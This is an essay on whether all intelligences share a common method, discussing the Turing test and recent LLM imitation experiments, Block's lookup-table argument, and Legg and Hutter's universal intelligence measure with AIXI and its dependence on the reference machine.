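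Suppose two pupils work out 37 × 24. One adds up twenty-four 37s, getting 37, 74, 111 and so on up to 888. The other multiplies 37 by 4 to get 148 and by 20 to get 740, then adds the two to get 888. They have computed the same function with similar brains, but by different methods.

The first pupil's work grows much faster as the numbers get larger. For 37 × 2,424, the first pupil has to do 2,424 additions. The second has to multiply eight pairs of single digits and add four rows, up from four pairs and two rows. Each further digit makes the first pupil's job roughly ten times as long, but gives the second only two more small multiplications and another row to add. The pupils also make different mistakes. If the first loses count by one, the answer to 37 × 24 comes out as 851 or 925. If the second forgets that the 2 in 24 stands for 20, it comes out as 148 + 74, or 222.

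Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that a computer model must be strongly equivalent to a person to explain how people think. Fodor had already drawn such a distinction in 1968, and The Brains Blog's *Is the mind is a Turing machine?* (2012) attributes some of the confusion over multiple realisation to mixing up the two kinds of equivalence. Universality guarantees that a program can be weakly equivalent to any computable intelligence, but strong equivalence depends on how the program works. A copy padded with extra steps, for instance, still uses the original's method.

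A system's timing and mistakes give some evidence about its method, but a programmer can fake both, so an observer who wants to be sure has to look inside the system.

### Sloman on Turing equivalence

Two systems are Turing equivalent if they can compute the same functions, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996), who coined "the space of possible minds", argued that the usual theory of computation is too general to explain what goes on inside a mind. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are abstract structures, such as a sequence of symbols on paper, rather than processes.

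Sloman wanted to start from machines whose internal states can vary independently, act on one another and play different causal roles. Some of these states would be "belief-like" and others "desire-like". A thermostat illustrates the difference very crudely. Its temperature reading changes to fit the room, while its setting makes the heating change the room, and the reading and the setting can each change without the other. Sloman expected to find many significantly different designs of this kind and called for a taxonomy of them. Minds could then have some structure in common without all having the same design.

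He also worried that a broad enough definition of computation would cover every physical process, so calling the brain a computer would tell us nothing about it. *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of the collection in which his chapter appeared, calls him too pessimistic, because some fairly natural conditions rule out things like buckets of water as computers. But a laptop running payroll software also meets those conditions, so his complaint that computation is too general to explain minds still stands.

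Petters and Jung (2024) develop Sloman's point in an unpublished preprint, *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*. A standard Turing machine receives its whole input at the start and then works alone until it stops. An animal's next input depends on what it has just done, and it may have only a moment to respond. Petters and Jung compare ordinary computation to bricks, which may all be equally good for building without making all houses equivalent. They agree that interaction and real-time operation don't let a system compute any new functions, so their argument is about what a description of a mind has to include and doesn't challenge universality.

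### Four tests for an account of intelligence

These disputes suggest four tests for any account of what intelligences have in common. The first is whether it excludes some systems. "They all compute" hardly excludes any, since on Wolfram's view the weather computes too. Block's guess about liquids and gases would rule out the weather, but we learn almost nothing from it about the systems that remain.

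The account should also hold for systems that are built differently. The position of the hand and cheek areas in the brain explains much about human amputees, but nothing about a creature without those areas. Agreement between pigeons and people is some evidence that an account holds more widely, and agreement between systems with no common ancestor would be stronger evidence.

A good account explains behaviour instead of restating it. Calling secobarbital and diazepam "dormitive" doesn't explain why they put people to sleep, because the word only means that they do. Saying that a system solves problems because it has general intelligence doesn't explain anything either, unless "general intelligence" refers to something about how the system works. The second pupil's use of partial products explains both the speed on long sums and the answer of 222.

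Finally, the account should predict cases that nobody has observed, which "jade is green" failed to do. The rule that every correct odd-or-even program must read the last digit does this on a small scale. It predicts that if someone smudges that digit, any such program will have to guess, whatever machine it runs on and whoever wrote it.

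## What behavioural tests show, and the case of the lookup table

Passing the Turing test can't be what all intelligences have in common, because many intelligent creatures would fail it. A crow that bends a wire into a hook can't type, and neither can a two-year-old child. An alien might be able to type but still fail because it knew nothing about human life.

Turing drew no conclusion from a machine failing his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses, for moral reasons, to lie. A judge could identify it just by asking whether it was a machine.

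### A test for being human

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the Turing test detects something peculiar to humans. He imagined islanders who have only seen seagulls fly, and who decide that a thing can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes and bats fail their test. French thought the Turing test had the same fault, and called it "virtually useless" as a test of intelligence.

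French's argument depends on what he called subcognition, the many low-level associations that people pick up by living in a human body and culture. For instance, people recognise a string of letters as a word a little faster if they have just seen a related word. A judge who knew the average times could compare them with a witness's. The judge could also ask the witness to rate names or unusual uses for objects. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal, that "Flugly" is a good one for a teddy bear, and that a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow. He thought nobody could write all these associations into a program, so only something that had lived a human life could give the human answers.

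The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions French's argument. Turing's set-up already hides voices from the judge, and it could hide reaction times too. People's ratings may also vary more than French supposed. For example, one contributor to the entry thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from his college days. A machine that learns might also acquire the associations much as children do.

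The point about learning has held up best. Large language models are trained to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and that text contains many human associations. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72,191 tests of how well AI systems imitate people. One of the six tasks was word association, which is close to what French had in mind.

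So French was probably wrong that a machine would need to have lived a human life to pass, but he was right that the test rewards resemblance to a particular group. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, mention earlier imitation games in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty is not a measure of their intelligence.

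The deflationary claim is informative only if there is a behavioural test that all intelligences can pass and thermostats can't. Thermostats fail the Turing test, but so do some intelligences. A supporter of the claim could instead use a different test for each kind of intelligence, with one for crows and another for aliens, but a thermostat would pass a test for thermostats.

### Machines that pass

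Machines have now passed the Turing test under controlled conditions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two preregistered experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each judge held typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes said which they thought was the person.

Jones and Bergen tested four programs. ELIZA, from the 1960s, mostly turns the user's own words back into questions. The other three were language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-405B from Meta. GPT-4.5 and Llama were each tested with two prompts. The shorter one told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The longer one also gave it the persona of someone young and rather introverted who knows internet culture and uses slang.

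Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73 per cent of its conversations. They chose Llama with the persona in 56 per cent, which was not reliably different from an even split. ELIZA was chosen in 23 per cent and GPT-4o, which had only the short prompt, in 21 per cent.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent. A paragraph of acting instructions doubled that score, though the model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. This would be very hard to explain if the test mainly measured intelligence.

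A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent means that the judges detected a real difference between the model and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the model fitted their idea of a person better than the people did.

Turing predicted, in effect, that a machine would fool the judges at least 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 did so even without the persona. But Turing meant the figure as a forecast, and it is a poor pass mark because ELIZA, which has no knowledge of anything, fell only seven percentage points short of it.

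Later experiments have mostly had similar results. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models also pass as human in fifteen-minute conversations. Segersven and Henttonen ran a version in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted that the judges would do better than chance, because the model would have been trained on far less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They also let the model write its own role prompt, so that a researcher's skill at writing personas would matter less.

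The prediction failed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which is easy to achieve in a small experiment. Their results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The judges' methods are more informative than the score. In a third of the exchanges they judged by language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and those judgements were wrong much more often than right. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, but did so in only 24 of the 178 exchanges.

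Machines have done less well in some variants of the Turing test. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), judges compared group discussions between people with ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3, and picked out the human discussion 61 per cent of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, although the researchers had expected them to be.

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen say it shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. Both descriptions are close to French's, though he meant his examples to show that machines would fail.

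A pass does show something, because keeping up a conversation about anything a judge raises takes memory, some arithmetic, an understanding of games and a rough idea of politics, among much else. The philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, fairly, that conversation, unlike sucking up dust, draws on abilities that are useful elsewhere. But how much it draws on them depends on the judge. A few minutes of small talk with a stranger takes very little, and the entry gives much more weight to repeated success in long conversations with expert judges.

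### The evidence we accept for other people

UC San Diego researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the experiment) and David Danks argued in a 2026 *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their central point, that with other people we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They argue that we judge people by what they say and how they solve problems, so demanding more of a machine is a double standard.

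They define general intelligence as breadth, meaning competence in many fields, and depth, meaning doing well in each. They don't rest their case on the Turing test. Erika Johnson, of the same university, describes three tiers of evidence in her account of the comment, and passing the Turing test belongs to the lowest, along with basic literacy. The second tier includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and point out that few humans reach the third.

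Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replied in the discussion below the Daily Nous article. He said that when we credit another person with intelligence, we know more than their answers. We also know that they are human, have a human brain, and aren't being fed answers by phone. A shopper can tell fruit at a glance, but if many people were making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. So it isn't prejudice to draw different conclusions from the same answers given by a person and by a computer.

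Maudlin is right that the same answer can support different conclusions when we know different things about its source. But he also says that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they produce their answers in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, and he admits that we don't yet know how we produce ours. Two methods can be alike at one level of description and different at another, so until someone says which similarities are the appropriate ones, we can't tell whether a language model satisfies his rule.

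Other commenters found weak points in the comment itself. Chen and colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story noticed that some of those tasks involve moving about, yet Chen and colleagues later call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body. Ali Hasan focused on their reply to the charge that language models lack a world model. They say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On that definition, anything that gives the right answers has a world model, whatever is inside it, so the answers can't be evidence of anything further about how the system works.

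None of this commits Chen and colleagues to the deflationary claim. They use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, as a doctor uses a fever as evidence of an infection, and they can do so while thinking that intelligence is more than behaviour. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. He regards this gap in understanding as important, and there could be no such gap if there were nothing to know beyond the systems' behaviour.

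### What no finite test can settle

Maguire, Moser and Maguire prove in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* that no finite amount of questioning settles which function a system computes. Suppose you are testing a sealed box that is meant to identify numbers as odd or even. You can ask as many questions as you like, choosing each one in light of the previous answers, but at some point you have to stop and give a verdict. If the box has been right every time, you might decide that it works. But a second box could give the same answers as the first except for one number you never tried, which it gets wrong. You would have asked the second box the same questions, received the same answers and reached the same verdict, and you would have been mistaken. So every way of testing gives the wrong verdict on some box.

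Maguire and colleagues conclude that a test can provide evidence of intelligence but can't settle whether something is intelligent. School examinations work the same way. Two hours of questions can't cover a whole subject, and a lucky pupil may have learned only the answers that came up, but an examiner can still learn a great deal from a well-designed paper. They say a good test has no easy way to pass without mastering the subject. Candidates shouldn't be able to predict the questions, the questions should come from many different areas, and some answers should depend on others, so that knowing isolated facts isn't enough.

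By that standard, asking strangers about their day is a bad test, because almost everyone who writes to strangers online has asked and answered the same questions. A much better test is for the judge to invent a card game, teach it to the witness and then change a rule.

Maguire and colleagues treat a passage from Ned Block as an informal statement of their result, but Block was making a different point. He claimed that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and that one might still be intelligent and the other not. More questions would reduce the uncertainty that the proof describes, since the answers would tell us more about how the box behaves. But they wouldn't help us tell which of Block's systems is intelligent, because on his account the two would always behave the same way.

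### Raising the standard

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted to make the test harder. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he arranges the possible tests in a series. The lowest, t1 (the small t stands for "toy"), covers programs that reproduce some fragment of what people do, such as playing chess. T2 is the ordinary Turing test, in which the candidate exchanges only words. T3 requires a robot that can also do everything a person can do in the physical world. A T4 candidate must also match a person's internal workings, down to having parts that surgeons could swap with ours, and a T5 candidate must be made of the same molecules.

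Harnad insists that to pass even T2, a candidate must be able to keep up a pen-pal correspondence for a lifetime, with many different people. No experiment with five-minute or fifteen-minute conversations comes close to meeting this standard. He thinks fooling 70 per cent of people once is scientifically meaningless.

He prefers T3 for two reasons. One is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines that he carries out by hand, rule by rule, a program that writes perfect letters in Chinese. He would understand no Chinese, so Harnad concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding. His other reason is that words have to be connected to the things they stand for. If a pen-pal encloses a photograph and asks about the blue object in it, a computer that handles only text has nothing to go on. (Many language models now accept pictures,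 so they would get past this example, though not past T3.)

Harnad regards T4 and T5 as too strict. He imagines that nine friends of forty years turn out to be artificial. Some have brains that work like ours, some don't, and a few have a different kind of blood. He asks which of them should lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none.

He is mostly asking whether a machine has experiences, which is a separate question from whether intelligences work alike, but one of his remarks bears directly on the deflationary claim. He points out that there are always more ways to produce part of what a system does than to produce all of it, because anything that does the whole must also do every part. A chess program, for example, can use methods that are no use for anything else. The remark concerns the number of substantially different designs that would work, not counting padded copies,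 and that number can only stay the same or fall as the test gets harder.

T4 and T5 require a candidate's internal structure to match a human's, so any candidate that passes shares that structure by definition. They are no longer behavioural tests, and an intelligent octopus would fail them.

### Block's lookup table

Block set out his objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The machine he described, now often called Blockhead, is a lookup table that anyone with unlimited time could in principle build.

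The builders first fix the length of the test, say an hour. A judge can type only so much in that time, so there are finitely many things the judge could type. The builders list every possible opening line and write one sensible reply to each. For each opening line and its reply, they then list everything the judge could type next and write one sensible reply to each of those, and so on until the hour is covered. The result is a tree that branches only where the judge has a choice, because the builders have already chosen the replies.

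During the test, the machine only keeps a record of the conversation so far, finds the entry that matches it exactly, and prints the reply stored there. If the judge asks whether it plays chess, the machine finds the entry for that question and prints "Yes, but badly". If the judge then asks why it plays badly, the machine finds the entry for the whole conversation up to that point and prints the reply stored there.

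Such a machine passes because the builders could see each whole conversation when they wrote each reply. It contradicts itself only where the builders thought a person would. It can refer back to a joke from half an hour earlier, or complain that the judge has asked the same thing twice. A judge can't catch it out with an unusual question, because the builders prepared a reply to every possible question. If the judge invents a card game, the builders have already learned the rules and written the machine's moves.

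Block denied that the machine was intelligent. It only matches strings of letters, and he put its intelligence at the level of a toaster's. All the intelligence in its replies came from the people who wrote them. Similarly, when you talk to someone by radio, you credit that person with the wit you hear, even though the radio produces every sound.

The table can only give replies that somebody has already worked out for it. Teachers also put their intelligence into their pupils, and the pupils are still intelligent, but a good pupil can answer questions the teacher never considered.

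Block concluded from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it, a view he called psychologism. If he is right, the argument from universality loses its fifth premise, which says that any system that behaves intelligently is an intelligence. A defender of that premise can consistently insist that the table is intelligent. The table would then be the best example for the deflationary claim, since it only matches strings and has very little in common with a brain. But the defender would have to call a machine intelligent even though it never works anything out.

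Block denies that one way of producing the behaviour counts as intelligence, but he leaves all the others open, so his conclusion doesn't establish that intelligences share a common structure.

### How big the table would be

Suppose that the judge types 100 words in a conversation, and that at each point ten words could plausibly come next. One word gives ten branches, two words give a hundred, and 100 words give 10^100. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If the builders could store one reply on each atom, they would run out of atoms at the eightieth word, and the full table would need the atoms of about 10^20 such universes.

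Ten plausible words is only a rough guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. With three choices at each point, the atoms would run out after about 168 words, which is still a short conversation. Even if every atom could hold a trillion replies, the table would cover only 92 words from the judge instead of 80. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, calculated in 2014 that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, a figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites.

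The entry also gives a calculation by the physicist Frank Tipler, which makes a different point. Tipler assumed that a human brain holds about 10^15 bits, which would fill more than 100 million books, and showed that a person who had to fetch and reshelve them all within 100 seconds would need the output of 300 million nuclear power plants. This is a good argument that a person couldn't run a brain-sized program by hand at that speed, but a computer could easily store that much data, since 10^15 bits is 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. Block's table, by contrast, is impossible because it has too many entries, no matter who or what looks them up.

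Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, used considerations of this kind to defend Turing. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he argued that the laws of physics limit how long a test any such machine could pass. One limit is the amount of information the universe can store. The speed of light sets a lower limit, because a bigger memory takes up more space and signals take longer to cross it. If the machine has thirty seconds to reply, the time Turing's witness took to do a sum, the entry it needs can't be more than fifteen light-seconds away. A solid ball of that radius contains something like 10^58 atoms. At one reply per atom, the table would run out after about 58 words from the judge.

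### How the table grows

Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, looked at how the table grows rather than its size at any one length. In 2006 lecture notes that Maguire and colleagues quote, he accepted that in principle "we can always simulate a person by building a huge lookup table". He developed his answer in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

Every further word from the judge multiplies the size of the table by ten. This exponential growth quickly exhausts any supply of memory. A person's brain needs only a little more memory for each extra word, to keep track of what people have said. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, treat this as one of the most important differences between two procedures. They usually call a procedure efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the length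 of the input, such as its square or its cube. A compact program that could hold a conversation would be efficient in this sense, but the table is nowhere near efficient.

Turing's sample sum adds two five-digit numbers. There are about eight billion pairs of such numbers, so an ordinary laptop could store every answer. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and no computer could store all those answers. Someone who can add in columns can use the same method for the longer numbers, with a wider sheet of paper. A judge who suspects that a machine is using a lookup table can therefore ask for longer sums.

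The table grows only across a series of tests of increasing length. For any one length its size is fixed, and complexity theory doesn't specify a size at which a table becomes unintelligent. No one has proved that a compact program can pass tests of every length. But if the brain is a physical thing with a finite capacity, human beings show that something of modest size can keep up a conversation for decades.

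### Does it matter that nobody could build one?

Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. He says that if an unintelligent system of any size could produce the right behaviour, then intelligence can't consist in behaviour.

This is hard to fault as a claim about what "intelligent" means. If being intelligent were just behaving in a certain way, the table would be intelligent in any universe with room for it. Some people accept this, but anyone who shares Block's reaction to the table has to give up the definition, even if our universe has too few atoms to build the table.

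Passing a behavioural test can be evidence of intelligence without being proof of it. Courts similarly accept fingerprints as evidence of identity because duplicates are so rare, although two people could in principle have the same ones. A complete lookup table of the kind Block describes can't exist in this universe for a long conversation, so a machine that passes a long test is certainly not using one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on these grounds that passing might be enough for intelligence given the laws of nature, even if it isn't enough by definition.

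The same entry points out that ruling out the table doesn't rule out every other way of faking intelligence. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about. We dismiss the table because it does no thinking when it replies and only repeats what its builders worked out in advance. That reason doesn't apply to a compact program, because nobody could have worked out all of its replies in advance. There may be other reasons to call a compact program unintelligent, but we would have to look at how it works to find them.

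### What a pass shows when resources are limited

Llama-3.1-405B, which judges couldn't reliably tell from a person when it had the persona prompt, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual sixteen bits each, that is about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A lookup table of that size, with ten choices for each word, would cover only about the first twelve words from the judge. So Llama doesn't look up whole conversations. It has to use the same stored material for vast numbers of different conversations, and so must anything else that passes a long and varied test and fits in the universe.

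This is a fact about the internal organisation of every such system, whoever builds it, much like the minimum of 22 comparisons for sorting ten items. An observer can infer it from the conversation and the size of the machine, but not from the conversation alone. So the deflationary claim is false in one small respect for intelligences that run on real hardware and can pass a test like this.

The respect is small, because ELIZA also reuses its material, and so does a program that answers everything with "Go on". It is harder to reuse material and still give good answers to questions that nobody could have predicted. A pass therefore shows very little if the judges' questions were predictable. People who chat with strangers tend to open with the same few greetings and questions, so in practice a short conversation may have far fewer branches than ten to the power of the number of words. A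 modest table of stock replies could cover many openings, and a system could combine it with some general ability and a knack for changing the subject. To rule that out, the judges would need plenty of time and questions like the one about the invented card game.

Even then, a pass doesn't show which method the machine uses, though time limits can narrow the choice further. A machine that adds any two twenty-digit numbers in a second can't be counting up from one of them, because at a billion steps a second that could take more than three thousand years. The methods people and computers use for such sums all split the numbers into digits or blocks and handle the carry from one to the next. Nobody has shown that all workable ways of holding a conversation share a feature as specific as carrying.

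## Measures of performance across many environments

French complained that the Turing test rewards being human. One way to avoid this is to replace the judge with tasks so varied that no species or culture has an advantage. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extended this idea to every environment a computer could simulate. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that definition into a formula that scores a system across all of them.

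### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses each round how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results may do better by changing its guess.

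An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, defined mathematically as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The letter μ stands for an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total never exceeds 1. The sign Σ means we add up the results for all computable environments.

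There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Each one has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. The length of a program also depends on which computer runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to choose one universal computer, the reference machine, to measure all the lengths.

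These measures give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in simple environments, which count for most of the score.

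The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can do nothing in any environment except chess. A crude learner that records which rewards followed which observations and actions scores higher than both. It still fails a game that rewards it for never repeating its last action, because it doesn't remember what it did last. It also does badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once and climbing brings a larger one a step later. Agents with more memory or foresight do better in these games and so score higher.

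### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and treats simpler ones as more probable, using the same weights as the formula. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation and lowers the rest. It then considers every sequence of future actions and outcomes, and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, searching all those futures would be infeasible.

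In a simple version with only two environments, a player has two buttons. In Left World only the left button gives a reward, and in Right World only the right one does. The reward for the correct button is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which adds up to 1. If the shortest description of Left World is 2 bits long and that of Right World is 5 bits long, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real descriptions would be much longer.)

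A miniature AIXI can't tell at first which world it is in, but it treats Left World as eight times as probable, so it presses left. If it gets a reward, it keeps pressing left. Otherwise it must be in Right World, so it switches to the right button and collects the remaining reward of 1/2. Its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2, or about 0.266. An agent that always presses left scores 0.25, and one that always presses right scores 0.031.

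### A broader behavioural test

AIXI might seem to count against the deflationary claim, because its definition describes a particular internal organisation: a stock of hypotheses, a way of revising them and a procedure for planning. If the best possible agent works like that, perhaps good agents have to work roughly like that too.

But Υ depends only on what an agent does. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and write that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". In reply to Block's lookup table argument, they say they don't mind whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

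Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The table stores what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to some fixed step, after which the agent repeats one action. This works because they discount later rewards, so the distant future hardly affects the score. In the button game, everything after round 20 is worth less than a millionth of the total.

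Universal intelligence is therefore still a behavioural test, though a much broader one than Turing's. It might even help the deflationary claim, which needs a test that crows, aliens and programs can all pass but thermostats can't. A minimum value of Υ could be the pass mark.

Legg and Hutter also refuse to include resource limits in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable as a point about the word "intelligence". But in practice limits on memory rule out the lookup table, so a definition without them omits our main reason for inferring anything about a system's internal workings from its success. According to Legg and Hutter, David Dowe argued instead that a candidate in the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of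 its subject. That would exclude the table, but the test would no longer be purely behavioural.

### The choice of reference machine

Nothing about left and right makes Left World simpler than Right World. The reference machine happened to have a shorter description for it. An engineer could build another machine that was identical except that it read those two descriptions the other way round. The new machine could still run every program, so it would be just as universal, but the scores would change:

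| Agent | Left World 2 bits, Right World 5 bits | Left World 5 bits, Right World 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Always presses right | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Starts with left, switches if unpaid | 0.266 | 0.156 |

The two specialists have swapped ranks. The learner, which had the best possible score on the original machine, now scores lower than an agent that always presses right.

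Changing the machine can greatly change an environment's weight, even though it alters the environment's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless for that reason, but each bit of difference doubles or halves the weight. Three bits change it by a factor of 8, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10^30.

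According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the universal machine changes the number of errors a pure predictor makes only by a constant, but AIXI can have no such guarantee. A predictor finds out the right answer after every mistake, whereas an agent finds out only what followed from the action it took and may never discover what would have happened otherwise.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct a universal machine on which one particular environment has a very short description. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no more reward once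 the agent departs from it. AIXI, running on that machine, follows the policy unless its expected future reward is already close to zero. It never discovers that departing from the policy wouldn't end its reward, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep getting a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half.

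Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI's score can be changed without changing AIXI, by choosing a different machine to set the weights of the environments. They give 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

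The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt rated machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, but the calculation had no stable answer. Another idea is to require a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard one, which leaves open whether the standard machine is natural.

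A defender of the measure could choose a machine that gives short descriptions to the environments agents actually meet. That seems sensible, but the measure would then depend on facts about the physical world as well as on the theory of computation.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why facts about the world are needed. Suppose a learner has to label three mushrooms, one small, one medium and one large, as edible or poisonous. There are eight possible ways to label them. The learner sees the correct labels for the small and medium mushrooms and has to guess the label of the large one.

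If both are edible, only two of the eight possibilities remain, one in which the large mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous. A learner that expects the large mushroom to be like the others is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is a learner that expects it to be different. The same happens whatever the first two labels are. Averaged over all eight possibilities, every learner, including one that tosses a coin, is right half the time.

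More evidence doesn't help the learner predict the labels it hasn't seen. Twenty mushrooms have 1,048,576 possible labellings. After the learner has seen nineteen labels, two labellings are left, and they disagree about the twentieth mushroom.

Now suppose that in some forest any mushroom larger than a poisonous one is also poisonous. Only four of the eight labellings are then possible: no mushroom is poisonous, only the large one is, the medium and large ones are, or all three are. A learner that assumes this rule will be right about the large mushroom in three of the four cases, because it has to guess only when the small and medium ones are both edible. A learner that assumes the opposite about large mushrooms will be right in as few as one of the four.

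A learner can do well across many tasks only if the tasks share regularities that its guesses fit. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the blog 4gravitons, makes the same point about heuristics: each is good for some things but not for others.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because the theorem weights all possibilities equally and their measure does not. They are right, but their weights assume that simple regularities are common, and what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

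Every successful learner must therefore favour some possibilities over others before the evidence settles the matter. Having such a preference is a very thin similarity, since the preference could be a written rule, the wiring of a brain or the entries in a table. A supporter of the deflationary claim could also call it just more behaviour, because it shows up in the learner's guesses. Still, it gives us a reason to expect some resemblance between learners that succeed in the same world, because they have the same regularities to exploit, much as Block's separately evolved eyes all have to deal with light.

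### LeCun against Hassabis

The theorem came up in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun's main example was chess. He said on a podcast that "we suck" at it because people are too slow and have too little memory to search through many lines of play. Two months later he developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. The paper claims that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

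Hassabis replied in a post on X, quoted in The Decoder, that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that a general system's architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

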